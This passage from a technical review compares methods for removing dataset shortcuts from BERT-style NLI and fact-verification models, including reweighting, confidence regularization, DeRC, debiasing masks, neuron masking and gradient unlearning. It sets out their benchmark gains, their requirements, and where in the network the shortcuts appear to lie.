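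Even "version 1" can refer to two different sets. The full set has 956 pairs, but Sae Lim and colleagues list 717, which is exactly the number left after removing the 239 original FEVER pairs. The choice of set changes what a shortcut can score. Each original pair belongs to a group of four, made from two claims and two pieces of evidence. If a model looks only at the claim and gets the original pair right, it gets the original claim wrong when the evidence is swapped. It also gets the new claim right with one piece of evidence and wrong with the other. The model therefore gets two of the four pairs right (50%), but only one of three (33%) when the original pair is removed.

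The remaining differences of about three points within each version probably come from training. Schuster and colleagues warn that results on such a small set vary between runs and even between servers. Their own baseline is 57.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points over five seeds.

Subtracting each study's own baseline only partly solves the problem, because gains also tend to be smaller on version 2. In *Mind the Trade-off*, PoE with a claim-only bias model gains 3.8 points on version 1 and 1.1 on version 2, while confidence regularization gains 2.6 and 1.8.

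Using one shared baseline for methods from different studies also distorts the gains. Wang, Wang and colleagues report a gain of 1.1 points on FEVER Symmetric for annealed two-stage reweighting because they subtract their own baseline of 64.4%. The gain is 2.4 points when measured from the baseline of Utama and colleagues.

### Gains over each study's own baseline

The next table gives changes in percentage points. For QQP and PAWS, the neuron-level rows use macro F1 and the other rows use accuracy. The two-stage figures for these datasets are differences between the accuracies that Ghaddar and colleagues list and their baseline.

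| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric (version) | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, annealed reweighting (Utama and colleagues) | −2.2 | +8.2 | +1.5 | +2.4 (probably 2) | −5.8 | +23.9 |
| Two-stage, annealed confidence regularization (Utama and colleagues) | −0.2 | +5.6 | +2.0 | +2.9 (probably 2) | −2.0 | +9.5 |
| End-to-end (Ghaddar and colleagues) | −1.3 | +8.8 | +1.3 | +8.7 (1) | −0.8 | +13.0 |
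| Residual connection, DeRC (Wang, Wang and colleagues) | −1.7 | +10.3 | +2.2 | +7.5 (probably 2) | −2.6 | +26.3 |
| Debiasing mask, small-sample bias model (Meissner and colleagues) | −2.5 | +6.7 | −1.1 | +0.8 (probably 2) | failed | failed |
| Debiasing mask, BERT-Tiny (Meissner and colleagues) | −2.1 | +5.9 | −0.7 | −0.7 (probably 2) | −2.5 | +0.1 |
| Neuron masking (Sae Lim and colleagues) | −1.8 | +4.7 | −2.1 | −1.2 (1), −1.0 (2) | −2.6 | +7.2 |
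| Gradient unlearning (Sae Lim and colleagues) | −0.9 | +3.0 | −0.7 | −0.8 (1), −1.1 (2) | −1.1 | +5.8 |

DeRC's PAWS gain is doubtful because its baseline may come from a different test set. If DeRC's FEVER Symmetric gain is on version 2, it is probably at least as impressive as the slightly larger end-to-end gain on version 1.

Self-debiasing looks better than neuron-level mitigation throughout this table. It gains more on HANS, and only the self-debiasing methods that retrain the model improve FEVER Symmetric by more than a point. The neuron-level methods don't make up for this by losing less in-distribution performance, except that gradient unlearning loses little on MNLI and QQP. They do worse even though they use information about the artifact that self-debiasing does not use.

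But the lead on HANS may reflect differences between the studies more than between the methods. When Sae Lim and colleagues retrained BERT, reweighting gained 2.7 points on HANS and PoE 4.1, less than the 4.7 points from neuron masking. Clark and colleagues had reported gains of 6.8 and 5.5 points for the same losses with a similar bias model. Within a single study, neuron masking matched retraining on HANS accuracy, though it lowered MNLI accuracy by about a point more and did worse by the separation estimate.

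The debiasing masks show a similar discrepancy. The masks lowered MNLI accuracy by 2.1 to 2.5 points in the original study, but Sae Lim and colleagues report a gain of 1.1 points over ordinary BERT. Their version used a bias model built for overlap, which may flag fewer examples than a self-debiasing one. They also measured accuracy on the part of MNLI with unfamiliar genres.

FEVER is the clearest case for retraining, which did better there than masking even with the same bias models.

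### What each method requires

Someone who has a trained model but not its training data can't use most debiasing methods, so the choice of method depends on more than accuracy.

| Method | Must the artifact be known? | Data needed | Main computation | Works on a finished model? | Easy to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | no | full training set | short bias-model run, then full training | no | no |
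| End-to-end | no | full training set | one training run | no | no |
| DeRC | no | full training set | one training run | no | no |
| Debiasing mask | no | full training set | bias model, then 12 epochs | yes | yes |
| Neuron masking | yes | validation examples | up to 12 GPU hours of analysis | yes | yes |
| Gradient unlearning | yes | validation and selected training examples | the same analysis, then about 1 hour | yes | if the old weights are kept |

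A mask search probably takes no less time than the causal analysis at this scale. Its 12 epochs would also take about 12 hours at the speed of ordinary fine-tuning in the study by Sae Lim and colleagues, although larger batches might shorten this somewhat. The causal analysis has to be repeated for each artifact because each needs its own biased activations, while a single self-debiasing run can address several.

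None of the methods needs to enlarge the final model. The two-stage framework of Utama and colleagues needs a second BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, as its bias model. The end-to-end framework adds about 0.5 million parameters during training, and DeRC adds a small classifier with about 2,300 parameters for three labels. A mask search needs one score per weight, but the finished mask needs only one bit per weight. A mask for all of BERT-base takes about 14 megabytes, compared with 440 for a second full model at standard precision.

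This makes it practical to store several masks for one model and switch between them, for example using the original weights on familiar data and a mask elsewhere. But someone has to decide which inputs need which mask. With a model as small as BERT-base, keeping both the original and a retrained copy gives almost the same flexibility. The storage saved matters more with larger models or many masks. Meissner and colleagues remove individual weights in no regular pattern, so the masked network is not automatically faster.

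Neuron masking is the only method in the table that needs no training examples once the model has been trained. This makes it the natural choice when someone knows the artifact and has the weights but not the data, although its results on FEVER are a reason to test the masked model carefully.

### Where in the network is the shortcut?

The studies also seem to disagree about where shortcuts are located in a model. Ghaddar and colleagues look for them in a low layer, Wang, Wang and colleagues find them in all layers, Meissner and colleagues prune mostly early layers, and Sae Lim and colleagues find the most influential neurons in the last two layers.

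The low-layer view assumes that low layers encode shortcuts, and the experiments of Ghaddar and colleagues partly support this. Without the noise that they add to layer 3, accuracy falls from 71.2% to 68.6% on HANS, from 63.8% to 61.6% on FEVER Symmetric and from 46.5% to 42.4% on PAWS. Adding noise to the tokens that the bias classifier attends to therefore helps, although they didn't compare it with noise spread evenly over all tokens. But layer 3 doesn't contain only shortcuts, since the bias classifier reached 92.9% accuracy on the QQP training examples without its restraining weight.

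Wang, Wang and colleagues found almost the same pattern when they probed the layers of RoBERTa and BERT. But a probe only measures what information a layer contains, and the finished model may not use that information.

The pruning rates in *Debiasing Masks* measure which weights the search can remove while keeping the debiasing loss low. In the mask that Meissner and colleagues analyze, the early layers lose more weights than the later ones, and the attention modules lose more than the other linear layers. They see this as a possible hint about where the model encodes bias, but they also point out that the last layers are highly specific to the task, so removing weights there may do more damage. The mask trained with the ordinary loss could help decide between these explanations. If it also removes mostly early weights, the pattern has little to do with bias. Meissner and colleagues don't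 report that mask's pruning rates by layer.

The causal analysis of Sae Lim and colleagues favors late layers partly because it changes activations only at the CLS token. But the top-layer neurons do respond to overlap, since switching from high-overlap to low-overlap activations changed the effects most in those layers. They may also respond to any other evidence for entailment. If so, masking them would lower the entailment score on all inputs, which fits the drop in $d$ on HANS.

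The four results measure different things, so they could all be true of one model. For example, if a hypothesis contains "not", the lowest layers represent the word at its own position, where a classifier on layer 3 can find it. Attention then carries the information to the CLS token, and removing some early attention weights would interrupt this. In the last layers, a few CLS neurons may hold the combined evidence for a contradiction, including the evidence from "not". Changing those neurons would have the largest effect on the answer, even though the shortcut began in much lower layers.

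If this picture is right, it matters where in the model one intervenes. A late correction acts after the model has mixed the shortcut with legitimate evidence, so it is hard to remove the shortcut without also removing some of the evidence. An early correction might be more selective, but word overlap involves many tokens and may not pass through a few identifiable weights. One could test this by searching for two masks on the same fine-tuned model, one limited to the first six layers and the other to the last six, and comparing how well the model separates entailed from non-entailed pairs on HANS with each mask applied.
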